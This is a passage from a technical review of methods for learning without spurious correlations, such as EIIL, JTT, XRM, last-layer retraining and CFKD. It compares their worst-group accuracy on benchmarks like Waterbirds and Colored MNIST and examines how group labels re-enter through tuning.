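GALA, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, trains an assistant model that is prone to shortcuts and splits the graphs by that model's mistakes. It then looks for the part that graphs with the same label share across the split. Their theorem also requires the split to separate the spurious parts, so the guarantee depends on what the assistant has learned. An assistant trained with ERM on data from the stable-colour process would rely on colour, and the split would separate the invariant feature instead.

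The methods were tested on four versions of the artificial graphs, each with three classes. The column headings show how often the invariant part and the spurious part each agree with the label.

| Method | 80% and 60% | 80% and 70% | 80% and 90% | 70% and 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.3% | 75.7% | 51.4% | 42.7% |
| EIIL | 77.0% | 74.3% | 51.5% | 39.7% |
| MoleOOD | 49.9% | 49.9% | 38.5% | 34.8% |
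| GIL | 83.5% | 82.7% | 51.8% | 40.1% |
| DisC | 60.5% | 54.3% | 45.1% | 39.4% |
| GALA | 84.3% | 83.7% | 76.4% | 72.5% |

MoleOOD, which infers environments, scored below ERM in all four versions, and in the last it was barely better than guessing among three classes. DisC, which tries to remove the part that a biased network learns first, also scored below ERM in all four, though its results varied a lot between runs. Chen and colleagues write that GIL, which also infers environments, underperformed ERM. On these artificial graphs it did so only in the last version, by 2.7 points, about the size of the variation between runs. On real drug molecules it scored below ERM in four of six datasets.

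More surprisingly, EIIL did no better than ERM in the last two versions, where the spurious part is the stronger cue, as EIIL's assumption requires, so a correct assumption is evidently not always enough. On the drug molecules, EIIL scored below ERM in five of the six datasets, mostly by two points or less but once by 12.

GALA did best in all four versions. But no version simply swaps the roles of the two parts in another, so the experiment doesn't include a pair like Colored MNIST and MCOLOR. On such a pair, GALA would receive the same pooled data twice and would have to fail on at least one of the two datasets.

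Chen and colleagues also describe how generated environments can backfire. Some methods for graphs estimate which part of a graph is invariant, then combine it with spurious parts from other graphs while keeping the label. Suppose the invariant part agrees with the label 75% of the time and the spurious part 85%, and the method mistakes the spurious part for the invariant one. In the new graphs, the spurious part still agrees with the label 85% of the time, but the truly invariant part now comes from a random graph and agrees only 50% of the time. The spurious part therefore has a larger advantage as a predictor in the generated data than in the original data.

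### Making the reference model more biased

One response to these failures is to train the reference model less, as Creager and colleagues did on Waterbirds. They expect the differences in performance between groups to shrink as training continues, which leaves the inference step with a weaker signal.

The background in Waterbirds is a less reliable cue than the bird, so EIIL can work even when the shortcut is not the most reliable feature, provided the network learns the shortcut first. Stopping training early might also help on Colored MNIST when few labels are wrong, since colour is still easier to learn than shape. But the right time to stop will vary between datasets, and a user without group labels has no obvious way to find it.

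Mishra and Liu (2022), in *Repeated Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, propose a different remedy:

1. Infer two environments with an ERM reference model, as in EIIL.
2. Train a new ERM model on the larger environment only.
3. Use that model to infer environments for the whole training set, and repeat.

The larger environment should contain mostly examples where the shortcut works, so a model trained on it should rely on the shortcut more. That model's mistakes should then match the shortcut's failures more closely. Mishra and Liu found that performance usually stopped improving within nine rounds.

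One test of repetition used MNIST digits pasted onto photographs. Each digit had its own background in about 98.5% of the training images, and the test images used entirely different pairings. Repetition did substantially better than EIIL. Over successive rounds, more of the images with unusual backgrounds ended up in the smaller environment, as intended. On Colored MNIST the gain was insignificant, because the first ERM model already relied almost entirely on colour.

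In another version of the dataset, 10% of the images in one source and 20% in the other had unusual backgrounds. ERM did best here. Repetition still improved on EIIL but did worse than IRM with the original environments, which Mishra and Liu attribute to the poor starting point.

In principle, repetition can also strengthen the wrong bias. For example, ERM learns shape on Colored MNIST when 5% of the labels are flipped. The larger environment then contains the images whose labels match their shape. Shape predicts the label 100% of the time there and colour still 85%, so the next model is even more likely to rely on shape. Mishra and Liu assume that the spurious features are more informative about the label than the causal ones, and they acknowledge that this may be hard to test in practice, especially for images.

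### What a user could check

Some failures are visible without group labels. A reference model can't reveal a shortcut if it predicts the same class for every example, as on CivilComments. It also can't reveal one if it makes no training mistakes, at least for methods that split the data by those mistakes. If the inferred environments contain very different proportions of each label, as on MNLI, even a good feature may look unstable. A training error as high as EIIL's on the house prices is another warning sign.

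Learning the wrong feature is harder to notice. If a check uses only the pooled data, then apart from chance, EIIL would have to pass it on both Colored MNIST and MCOLOR or fail it on both.

A person can sometimes tell whether ERM has learned the shortcut by looking at the inferred environments. On Waterbirds, if it has, the smaller environment would contain mostly birds on unusual backgrounds. On Colored MNIST with few flipped labels, the smaller environment would contain digits whose labels are plainly wrong, which would suggest that ERM had learned shape and that EIIL should not be used. Creager and colleagues also mention using inferred environments to find groups on which a model does badly. Inspection requires knowledge of the task, but recognising a shortcut in a set of pictures is easier than thinking of it beforehand. Inspection will work less well for shortcuts that people can't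 see, such as scanner noise.

Another option is to obtain labelled data from a second environment. *Feature Matching Intervention* (Li and Xie, 2025) uses such data to test whether ERM has learned a spurious feature, an assumption on which its method depends completely. The method trains a second model on a subsample in which each of ERM's predictions is right exactly half the time. If ERM has learned colour on Colored MNIST, colour no longer predicts the label in the subsample, but shape still does. If ERM has learned shape, the same step removes shape and leaves colour. Training needs only one environment, but the test needs the second for validation. If the test finds no evidence against ERM, Li and Xie keep the ERM model.

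Even a few labelled examples from the test environment can be very informative. ERM scored 14.5% in the test environment of Colored MNIST and 80.1% in that of MCOLOR. With 20 labelled images from the test environment, checking whether ERM gets at least half right would identify the dataset correctly more than 99.9% of the time. But this works only because the spurious feature behaves so differently in the test environment. If colour still agreed with the label 85% of the time there, ERM would do well whether or not colour was spurious. A fall in accuracy can also have other causes, such as blurrier images.

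Good performance in a new environment doesn't prove that a model has found the right features. In one of Mishra and Liu's simulated regressions, their method had a lower test error (14.7) than ERM (17.0) or IRM (27.1), but its error in the causal coefficients was higher than both (0.49, against 0.44 for ERM and 0.25 for IRM). The test environment was much noisier than the training environments, and they warn that choosing a model by its error on such data can lead away from the causal solution.

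Even valid environment labels may not be enough. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, show that finding the invariant features can be computationally too hard although the data determine them. In the cases they construct, an exhaustive search succeeds with a moderate amount of data, but any fast algorithm that did so would contradict a standard kind of hardness assumption. They also analyse how much data one needs when the environments are similar. Under certain shifts caused by the label, the number of examples at which recovery becomes possible is proportional to

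k(d − k) / (|E| · γ²),

where d is the number of dimensions, k the number of invariant ones, |E| the number of environments, and γ a measure of how much the environments differ. Halving γ therefore quadruples the data required.

Zhou and colleagues propose simple diagnostics of this diversity, which could show a user that the available environments are too alike. The diagnostics would be less useful for inferred environments, which can differ greatly and still be wrong. For example, when EIIL splits Colored MNIST by whether the label was flipped, the relation between shape and label differs as much as possible between the two environments.

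## Whether group labels return through tuning

Methods that learn from a biased model's mistakes have to stop training that model at the right time. Researchers usually try several settings and keep the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires a group label for every validation example. A method can therefore train without group labels and still depend on them, and whoever supplies them has to know what the spurious feature is.

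Average accuracy can be computed without group labels, but it barely reflects performance on small groups. In the Waterbirds training set, 73% of the images are landbirds on land and 1.2% are waterbirds on land. If the validation data had the same proportions, raising accuracy on waterbirds on land from 60% to 90% would add only 0.35 points to the average, and a half-point drop in accuracy on landbirds on land would more than cancel that gain.

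### Labels in EIIL and Just Train Twice

Creager and colleagues are open about this. On CivilComments, they chose the constant classifier by searching 32 combinations of settings (16 for the reference model times two for GroupDRO). The labels used in that search made up for a reference model that had found no shortcut.

On Waterbirds the labels came in less directly. Creager and colleagues took GroupDRO's settings from Sagawa and colleagues, who had chosen them using the validation set, and avoided early stopping in the final model to limit any further influence from validation data. But without background labels, nobody could have seen that one epoch (a single pass through the data) suited the reference model better than longer training. For the census experiment, Creager and colleagues evaluated 20 settings of each method on the test set itself and kept the best. They describe the resulting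 figures as overly optimistic for every method but still useful for comparing methods.

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, measured how much their method (JTT) depends on group labels. JTT has two settings that ERM lacks: how long to train the first model, and how much extra weight to give the examples that model misclassifies. They tuned both, along with the learning rate and regularisation, by worst-group validation accuracy. They then repeated the tuning with average validation accuracy, for JTT and two other methods that use no group labels in training, Learning from Failure and CVaR DRO. CVaR DRO minimises the loss on the fixed fraction of examples that currently have the highest loss.

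| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | Waterbirds, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, tuning with group labels improved worst-group test accuracy more than using JTT did. Without group labels in validation, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell by 24 points on Waterbirds and 40 on CelebA. This put it below plain ERM tuned with the labels, which reached 72.6% and 47.2%.

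Evan Liu and colleagues found that tuning for average accuracy typically selects weaker regularisation and longer training. JTT is sensitive to both. It did well on Waterbirds when the first model trained for 40 to 60 epochs, and worse outside that range.

JTT doesn't need many group labels, however. With a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set, or 119 images, it still reached 86.9%. With a twentieth, or about 60 images, it fell to 76.0%, which is unsurprising, since so small a set would contain only around seven waterbirds on land. On CelebA, JTT kept its full result with a twentieth of the validation set (993 portraits). Evan Liu and colleagues point out that even to label this small set, the user must know about the spurious correlation and define the groups accordingly.

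### Selection rules compared in 2023

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, asked whether a better selection rule could replace the labels. They trained over 10,000 models, using 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. For six of the datasets, they compared early-stopping rules with an oracle that picks the point in training with the best worst-group accuracy.

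| Rule for choosing the stopping point | Mean loss against the oracle | Loss on CelebA | Loss on CheXpert (chest X-rays) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 1.8 points | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| Highest class-balanced accuracy | 2.7 points | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| Highest worst-class F1 score | 5.1 points | 13.4 | 5.4 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 15.0 points | 18.6 | 30.9 |

Worst-class accuracy is the accuracy on whichever label the model handles worst, so computing it requires only the ordinary labels. Selecting models by worst-class accuracy recovered most of the performance lost by selecting them on overall accuracy. Yang and colleagues concluded that validation group labels may be unnecessary with a good selection rule.

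That conclusion holds best where the worst group belongs to a rare class. Only 15% of the people in CelebA's training portraits are blond, and ERM does worst on blond men, so a model with low accuracy on the blond class will usually have low accuracy on blond men too. Selecting models by worst-class accuracy doesn't help when the shortcut works equally well for every class. On the pooled images of Colored MNIST, a model that uses colour is right 85% of the time for each label and one that uses shape is right 75% of the time, so this rule would select the model that uses colour.

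Good model selection also can't make up for a method that adds little. When there were no group labels in training or validation and models were selected by worst-class accuracy, JTT averaged 60.1% worst-group accuracy over the 12 datasets, compared with 59.9% for ERM. GroupDRO averaged 64.5% by treating each class as a group.

The Waterbirds validation set has balanced backgrounds within each class, so half of its waterbirds are on land, compared with 5% in training. A model that relies on the background will therefore do badly on at least one class, and its worst-class accuracy will be low. Tuning on worst-class accuracy requires no background labels, but they were already used to assemble the set. Evan Liu and colleagues count a group-balanced validation set as another form of the same assumption.

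### Twin networks and flipped labels

Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, argue that using group labels for tuning defeats the purpose of environment inference. Their own method, cross-risk minimisation (XRM), comes with a selection rule that needs none:

1. Assign each training example at random to one of two networks, the twins, and train each twin on its own half.
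2. At every training step, classify each example with the twin that does not train on it. If that prediction is confident, it will often replace the example's label.
3. Repeat this with different settings, and keep the pair of twins with the most changed labels at the end.
4. Restore the original labels. Put every example that at least one twin gets wrong in one environment, and the rest in the other.

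In the second step, the label changes to the predicted class with probability

(p − 1/C) · C / (C − 1),

where p is the probability that the held-out twin gives to its prediction and C is the number of classes. With two classes this is 2p − 1. Suppose a twin has never trained on a certain waterbird on land, and judges from the background that it is a landbird with p = 0.9. The label then changes to "landbird" with a probability of 0.8. At p = 0.6 the probability is only 0.2, and at p = 0.5, as in an untrained network, it is 0.

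The other twin now trains on this waterbird as a landbird, so it relies more on the background and makes more confident mistakes about the first twin's images. Pezeshki and colleagues call this an echo chamber. Ideally, the twins end up classifying every usual pairing of bird and background correctly and every unusual one incorrectly, and the fourth step then separates the two kinds of pairing.

Holding out half of the data also removes the need to stop training at the right moment. A large network eventually memorises the exceptions in its training set, but it can't memorise images it never trains on. Pezeshki and colleagues report that an earlier approach to finding environments led to 79% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with the best stopping point and 68% without it.

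The fourth step also works on validation data, so XRM supplies groups for tuning the final model too. Pezeshki and colleagues form a group from each combination of label and inferred environment, train GroupDRO on these groups, and choose its settings by worst-group accuracy on the inferred validation groups. They use the true groups only to report test results.

Counting changed labels is a reasonable selection rule if confident held-out mistakes come from a shortcut. On Waterbirds, the count correlated strongly with final worst-group accuracy, and many settings gave nearly the best result. However, measuring that correlation required true group labels, so a user without them couldn't check it on a new dataset.

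The rule can also favor a useless split. Twins that confidently predict "landbird" for every image would change the label of every waterbird, which gives a high count but splits the images by class instead of background. EIIL reached the same solution on CivilComments. To exclude it, Pezeshki and colleagues add a rule that uses no group labels and discards settings where the twins misclassify all the examples of one class.

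Wrong labels can also cause confident mistakes on held-out data. Pezeshki and colleagues mention CrossSplit, which similarly trains two networks on separate halves of the data but treats such mistakes as signs of wrong labels. A user therefore has to decide which interpretation suits the data.

### What XRM achieved and where it fails

Pezeshki and colleagues report XRM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds as about 87% in their text and 88.1% in their main table, which averages ten runs. The table below compares GroupDRO's results using groups from three different sources.

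| Dataset | Classes as groups | Human group labels | XRM groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.3% | 86.5% | 88.1% |
| CelebA | 68.4% | 88.3% | 89.1% |
| MultiNLI | 68.6% | 73.4% | 72.1% |
| CivilComments | 66.6% | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| Colored MNIST | 9.9% | 10.1% | 69.7% |

On the first four datasets, XRM and human labels give almost the same average. XRM gains much more on Colored MNIST because the human labels there are the two original environments, and training GroupDRO on these does not stop it from relying on colour. XRM instead separates the images whose colour disagrees with the label. Its 69.7% is still impressive because the validation data had the same colour correlations as the training data, whereas Arjovsky and colleagues had used the test environment to choose their settings.

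XRM's inferred groups match human labels when used with GroupDRO, but they did worse on Waterbirds with two other methods. When Pezeshki and colleagues reweighted the groups, XRM's groups gave 82.0% and human labels 87.3%. When they discarded examples until all groups were equally large, the figures were 77.7% and 87.1%.

In another version of the paper, Pezeshki and colleagues report 86.1% on Waterbirds with XRM and 88.0% with human labels, so it is uncertain which performs better. In the text, they call JTT, at 58.9%, the second-best method without group labels. But both versions of their table also list BAM, a bias-amplification method that averages 79.8% on the first four datasets. XRM averages 80.4% in one version and 79.4% in the other. XRM is competitive, but these results don't establish that it is the best method of its kind.

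XRM does not need group labels for tuning, but it still needs an assumption. Pezeshki and colleagues tested it on four versions of Colored MNIST, which vary whether shape or colour is invariant and which of the two is more reliable in training.

| Invariant feature | Reliability of shape in training | Reliability of colour in training | ERM, test accuracy | XRM with GroupDRO, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
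| Shape | 75% | 85% | 37% | 71% |
| Shape | 85% | 75% | 67% | 82% |
| Colour | 75% | 85% | 85% | 57% |
| Colour | 85% | 75% | 75% | 40% |

XRM does better than ERM whenever shape is the invariant feature and worse whenever colour is. It helps even in the second row, where colour is the weaker predictor, so its success depends on which feature a network learns faster and not simply on which predicts better. The first and third rows, Colored MNIST and MCOLOR, have identical pooled data, as do the second and fourth. Pezeshki and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could tell from such data whether to apply ERM or XRM, so a user still has to assume that the feature a network learns first is the spurious one.

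### Blurring the inputs of a finished model

In August 2026, Kumar's *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* proposed a much simpler way to avoid choosing a stopping point. Kumar trains a model by ERM to convergence, then blurs every training image and records whether the predicted class changes. Kumar argues that the model classifies typical images by a shared rule, such as "water means waterbird", which survives blurring, but memorises the exceptions one by one, and that blurring is more likely to change these memorised predictions.

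The test requires two forward passes per training image, one with the original and one with the blurred copy. It needs no threshold, because the prediction either changes or doesn't. Kumar then splits each class by whether the prediction changed and retrains the network from its original starting point, sampling the four groups equally often.

On Waterbirds, the test flagged 70.7% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, but only 7.3% and 3.5% of the birds on their usual backgrounds. Retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the same procedure used true group labels.

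Of the 462 flagged images, 293 still showed birds on their usual backgrounds, because such images are so much more common. Kumar considers these false alarms fairly harmless, but they weaken the correction. By Kumar's counts, equal sampling raises the share of waterbirds that appear on land from 5% to about 26%, and of landbirds on water from 5% to about 18%. True labels would bring both to 50%. The background therefore remains a useful cue after rebalancing, which probably explains much of the five-point gap.

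Some settings still have to be chosen. Kumar used a blur about a tenth of the image wide, to destroy fine detail while keeping coarse structure and colour, and never tried other sizes in this procedure. This rule of thumb needs no group labels, but it suits Waterbirds well because a lake is still recognisable when blurred. If the shortcut were fine-grained, such as scanner noise, blurring would remove it and might flag the typical images instead. Choosing a perturbation therefore involves guessing what the shortcut looks like.

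Kumar used the same optimiser and number of epochs for all three models but doesn't explain why. These choices matter because Kumar's preliminary experiments suggest that the signal appears only at convergence, and because Sagawa and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy depends heavily on regularisation and training length. The evidence also comes from one dataset and one random seed. Kumar presents it as a first observation rather than a full study, which seems right.

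### Using a few labels directly

If 119 labelled images are enough to tune JTT, they might also be useful for training. Pezeshki and colleagues note that a small set with group labels is enough to fine-tune the last layer of a network and reach excellent worst-group accuracy. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson described this approach, last-layer retraining, in 2022. It trains a network by ERM, freezes all but the last layer, and refits that layer on a small set in which all groups are equally common.

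This works if ERM has learned to represent both the bird and the background but gives the background too much weight in the final decision. Yang and colleagues found support for this on datasets dominated by a spurious correlation, where rebalancing only the classifier improved worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points over ERM, while rebalancing only feature training lowered it by 0.3. They had no background labels in this experiment, so they could balance only the classes. Rebalancing the classifier didn't help with some other kinds of shift, such as attributes that are rare in every class, so ERM's features aren't always good enough.

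Last-layer retraining also had the best average in their comparison without group labels, at 66.2%, and reached 89.0% on Waterbirds. The Waterbirds result may be largely due to the balanced validation set. The method normally refits the last layer on held-out data, and on Waterbirds, balancing the classes in that data would also balance the backgrounds. CRT, a similar method that retrains the classifier with balanced classes, reached only 76.3% on Waterbirds but had almost the same average over all datasets, at 66.1%.

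Several variants try to get more from a limited number of labels:

- Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, trains the features and the classifier on separate parts of the data. The method has one setting of its own, the share of data for each part, and can work with group labels in the validation set alone. Nguyen reports that it compares well with GroupDRO and JTT.
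- Spread Spurious Attribute, as *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) describes it, uses a small labelled set to train a model that predicts the group of every other example, then runs GroupDRO on the predictions.
- Automatic feature reweighting refits the last layer with more weight on an early model's mistakes, and needs group labels only for validation. Pezeshki and colleagues list it at 90.4% on Waterbirds and 82.0% on CelebA.

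The argument for using labels directly is strong when the shortcut is known. Labelling the backgrounds of a hundred bird photographs takes a few minutes, so a method that loses several points of accuracy to avoid this work saves very little time. But someone who doesn't know the shortcut doesn't know what to label. They need a method that also tunes without group labels, and XRM and Kumar's procedure are both attempts at one. A user who suspects a shortcut but isn't sure may benefit from combining the approaches by inferring environments first, looking at the images in them, and labelling a small set if the shortcut becomes obvious.

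### What a fair test would hold fixed

Published comparisons often include methods tuned with different amounts of group information. For example, Pezeshki and colleagues list EIIL on Waterbirds at 78.7% with group labels in validation and 64.5% without, both figures taken from earlier publications. Comparing XRM's 88.1% with either figure also means comparing different hyperparameter searches and possibly different networks.

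A fair test would give every method the same pretrained network, training and validation images, and number of settings to try. It would also set a limit on group labels and count every use of them, including choosing when to stop training, reusing settings from earlier papers, and building a balanced validation set. If the limit were 119 labelled images, JTT could use all of them for tuning, while last-layer retraining could fit the final layer on some and choose its settings with the rest. If no group labels were allowed, the validation set should have the same mix of groups as the training set, and researchers should fix the selection rule before anyone looks at worst-group accuracy.

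ERM and simple class balancing should get the same search, since GroupDRO on classes alone beat JTT when neither had group labels. The test should also include datasets such as MCOLOR, where the feature a network learns first is the right one. Otherwise a method could do well just by always suppressing whichever feature is learned first. Worst-group accuracy should not be the only score. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. This means that a larger share of their predictions of some class were wrong, which in a medical test could mean many more false alarms.

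## Results with several shortcuts, real data and missing groups

Adding MCOLOR to a comparison makes it fairer, but the comparison still tests one shortcut at a time, and the researchers planted that shortcut and left exceptions to it in the training data. Someone with a new collection of medical scans may face several shortcuts, may not know any of them, and may have no exceptions to learn from. Without exceptions, no way of dividing the data can help.

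### Shortcuts without exceptions

Suppose we have 1,000 photographs, half of cows and half of camels.

| Photographs | No exceptions | 1% exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 500 | 495 |
| Cow on sand | 0 | 5 |
| Camel on grass | 0 | 5 |
| Camel on sand | 500 | 495 |

If no photographs break the correlation between animal and background, the probability of a cow given grass is 1 in any environment that contains grass, however we divide the photographs. The background therefore passes the invariance test under every partition. A reference model that uses the background makes no mistakes, so EIIL has no errors to split the photographs by. Even true group labels don't help GroupDRO, because only two of the four groups have members and a model that uses the background classifies both correctly.

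With 1% exceptions, a revealing partition exists. If we put the ten exceptions in one environment and the other 990 photographs in another, the probability of a cow given grass is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. But a method has to find those ten photographs. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculate what share of a biased model's mistakes are exceptions. If the shortcut agrees with the label with probability ρ, and the model departs from the shortcut with probability ε, the share is

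(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)].

If ε is 2% and 5% of the examples are exceptions, as in Waterbirds, exceptions make up 72% of the mistakes. If only 1% of the examples are exceptions, they make up 33% of the mistakes, or about ten of the 30 we would expect in our example.

Knowing which examples are the exceptions doesn't solve the problem either. In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave GroupDRO the true groups on versions of Colored MNIST. GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy was 72.7% when colour agreed with the label in 90% of the training images and 70.7% at 95%, but only 38.7% at 99%.

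Their own method, SCER, reached 73.0%, 72.8% and 56.0%. It averages the network's features over each group. The difference between red and green images with the same label gives a spurious direction, and the difference between labels within one colour gives a core direction. SCER then minimises

worst-group loss + λₛ · S − λ_c · C,

where S and C measure how strongly the classifier's weights follow the spurious and core directions, and λₛ and λ_c set how much each counts.

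### One missing group

Park and colleagues also removed one of the four groups from training. Half of the images combined the first label with its usual colour, 40% combined the second label with its usual colour, and 10% showed the second label in the other colour. Worst-group accuracy was 59.6% for SCER, 44.1% for GroupDRO and 9.7% for ERM.

Missing one group is a milder problem than a perfect correlation. One label still occurs in both colours, and one colour still occurs with both labels, so the three remaining groups are enough to estimate both directions. If the last 10% were missing too, no label would occur in both colours, and there would be no spurious direction to estimate.

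SCER normally needs a group label for every training example, but Park and colleagues also tried it with groups inferred by EIIL. On Colored MNIST, SCER reached 72.6% test accuracy, compared with 68.2% for GroupDRO and 58.5% for IRM using the same inferred environments. The lead over GroupDRO is smaller than the standard deviation of either result (5.5 and 7.0 points). EIIL's environments agreed with the true split more than 95% of the time, so this test is weak evidence of how SCER would perform if EIIL had picked out the wrong feature.

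### Models that disagree

Two methods from 2022 respond to a perfect correlation by learning several possible rules and postponing the choice between them. DivDis, which Lee, Yao and Finn proposed in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, trains a network with several output heads. Every head has to fit the labelled training data, but on unlabelled data from the target environment, training makes the heads' predictions as independent of one another as possible. D-BAT, from *Agree to Disagree* by Pagliardini and colleagues, trains separate models in sequence and penalises agreement on unlabelled data. For two models that give "cow" the probabilities p₁ and p₂, the penalty is

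−log[p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂].

If both models assign a probability of 0.9 to the same class, the penalty is 1.71. If one assigns 0.9 and the other 0.1, it falls to 0.20. On unlabelled photographs of cows on sand, the models can reduce the penalty if one bases its predictions on the animal and the other on the background.

The unlabelled photographs therefore have to include such combinations. If cows stand on grass there too, a model that relies on the animal and one that relies on the background will always agree, so training the models to disagree pushes them towards some other difference, which may be useless. Someone still has to find data in which the shortcut fails, even though they don't have to name it.

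Someone also has to choose a model. With DivDis, this can be done by labelling a few target examples on which the heads disagree, or by inspecting heatmaps of what each head uses. For cows and camels, one correctly labelled cow on sand would be enough to choose between an animal model and a background model. Noisy labels make this harder. With the 25% label noise of Colored MNIST and random colours in the target data, a majority vote over 11 labelled disagreements would favour shape about 97% of the time.

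### Five corrections with very few exceptions

Another way to handle a perfect correlation is to create and label the missing examples. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) edits each image until the model's prediction changes, then asks a teacher whether the true class has changed too. If it hasn't, the edit has probably altered a shortcut, and CFKD adds the edited image to the training data with the original label. CFKD's inventors reported that the method works even when the unusual groups are empty.

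Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared CFKD with four other corrections.

| Method | What it does | Group labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer retraining | Refits the last layer on equally large groups | For the refitting data |
| GroupDRO | Minimises the loss of the worst-off group | For all training and validation data |
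| P-ClArC | Removes the direction of the shortcut from the network's features | For a representative subset |
| RR-ClArC | Penalises sensitivity to that direction | For a representative subset |
| CFKD | Adds edited images that a teacher has judged | None |

They applied all five to networks already trained by ERM. Each dataset except the follicle images had 800 training and 200 validation images. In the versions below, each of the two unusual groups made up 1% of these, or eight training and two validation images. The scores average the accuracies on the four groups, and methods that need group labels used the true ones.

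| Dataset and shortcut | ERM | Last layer | GroupDRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, background brightness (planted) | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling faces, watermark (planted) | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair, sex (natural, but strengthened) | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Breast cancer, hospital's colour tint (natural, but strengthened) | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
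| Ovarian follicles, size (natural) | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

CFKD led by 11 to 15 points on the planted shortcuts, but by only 1.2 points on the follicles, where last-layer retraining came second. That lead is tiny because the follicle test set has only about 150 images. In a second version of the cancer data with only one rare group, CFKD and RR-ClArC did not improve the score, while last-layer retraining raised it from 75.4% to 81.8%.

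The conditions probably favoured CFKD. Last-layer retraining normally uses held-out data, but here, except on the follicles, it used 32 training images that the network had already mostly memorised. CFKD's teacher was a classifier trained on a balanced version of the data, which a user with a biased dataset doesn't have. Delzer and Bender intend the teacher to stand in for a human expert, but with four edits per training and validation image, that expert would have to judge about 4,000 images. Bender is one of CFKD's inventors.

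The other methods did worse without true group labels. Delzer and Bender tried to infer the groups with SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps of the image regions that influenced each prediction. They got usable labels for only five of the nine dataset versions, and usually had to draw the clusters by hand. They doubt that someone who didn't know the shortcut could repeat this. On the follicles, the inferred labels lowered last-layer retraining from 82.7% to 76.1% and RR-ClArC from 79.8% to 68.8%, which is worse than no correction.

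Tuning was unreliable even with true labels. A group with two validation images can only have an accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%, so one image can decide which settings look best.

### Groups inferred in 2026

Neural classification trees, a method from Garg and colleagues, keep the inferred groups in the finished classifier. The method first trains a network for one to three passes through the data. Within each class, it sends the correctly classified examples to an "easy" branch and the rest to a "hard" one, then trains a separate output for each branch. It can repeat the split once more. At test time, the branch with the highest score determines the class.

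The table compares this method with ERM and with GroupDRO given the true groups. The figures are worst-group accuracies, except for the skin images.

| Dataset | ERM | Classification tree | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (planted shortcut) | 63.3% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Colored MNIST with five classes (planted shortcut) | 0.0% | 72.9% | 78.5% |
| MNIST with few 8s (planted rare subclass) | 93.9% | 93.7% | 96.8% |
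| CelebA hair colour (natural correlation) | 40.3% | 86.1% | 89.3% |
| Skin lesions without a patch (natural artefact), AUROC | 0.922 | 0.924 | 0.923 |

On Waterbirds, the hard branches captured 82% of the landbirds on water and 74% of the waterbirds on land. The tree therefore comes within about three points of the oracle on Waterbirds and CelebA without training group labels. Garg and colleagues also tuned it without them, using 50 to 100 trials per dataset and choosing settings by the worst accuracy among the inferred groups. This score ranked checkpoints much as true worst-group accuracy did on CelebA (rank correlation 0.92) but not on the digits with few 8s (0.43), because ERM already classified most of the 8s correctly and few of them were among its mistakes.

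The three methods perform almost equally on the skin images, the data most relevant to medicine. Many benign lesions have a coloured patch beside them, and heatmaps suggest that the tree's easy branch uses the patch. However, AUROC is the probability that a malignant lesion scores higher than a benign one, and relying on patches does little to change that order if no image in the comparison contains one. Malignant lesions with patches would provide a better test, but the dataset has no such group. A missing group can therefore make a shortcut hard to detect in testing as well as in training.

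*ProME*, from August 2026, appears to outperform the oracle, GroupDRO. Its worst-group accuracy was 93.1% on Waterbirds, compared with 91.4% for GroupDRO, 89.3% compared with 88.9% on CelebA, and 78.7% compared with 70.0% on CivilComments. Its reported accuracy in separating exceptions from usual cases on Waterbirds implies that about 96% of the exceptions fall in the low-support half of its median split.

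However, the inferred environments contribute little to the final score. After training, ProME refits the last layer of several saved networks on validation data with group labels, and keeps the network with the highest worst-group accuracy on that data. In a controlled comparison on Waterbirds, four variants of the first stage ranged from 69.0% to 81.2% before refitting and from 90.3% to 91.6% after it. The score after refitting was 90.7% without the invariance penalty and 90.3% with it. Ordinary last-layer retraining, which infers no environments, reaches 92.9% on Waterbirds in the published results that the paper quotes.

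On CivilComments, last-layer retraining reaches only 70.1% in the same published results, so something else must explain the other 8.6 points. The environments seem unlikely to explain them, since the first-stage variants differed by only 0.34 points after refitting in a shorter experiment on that dataset.

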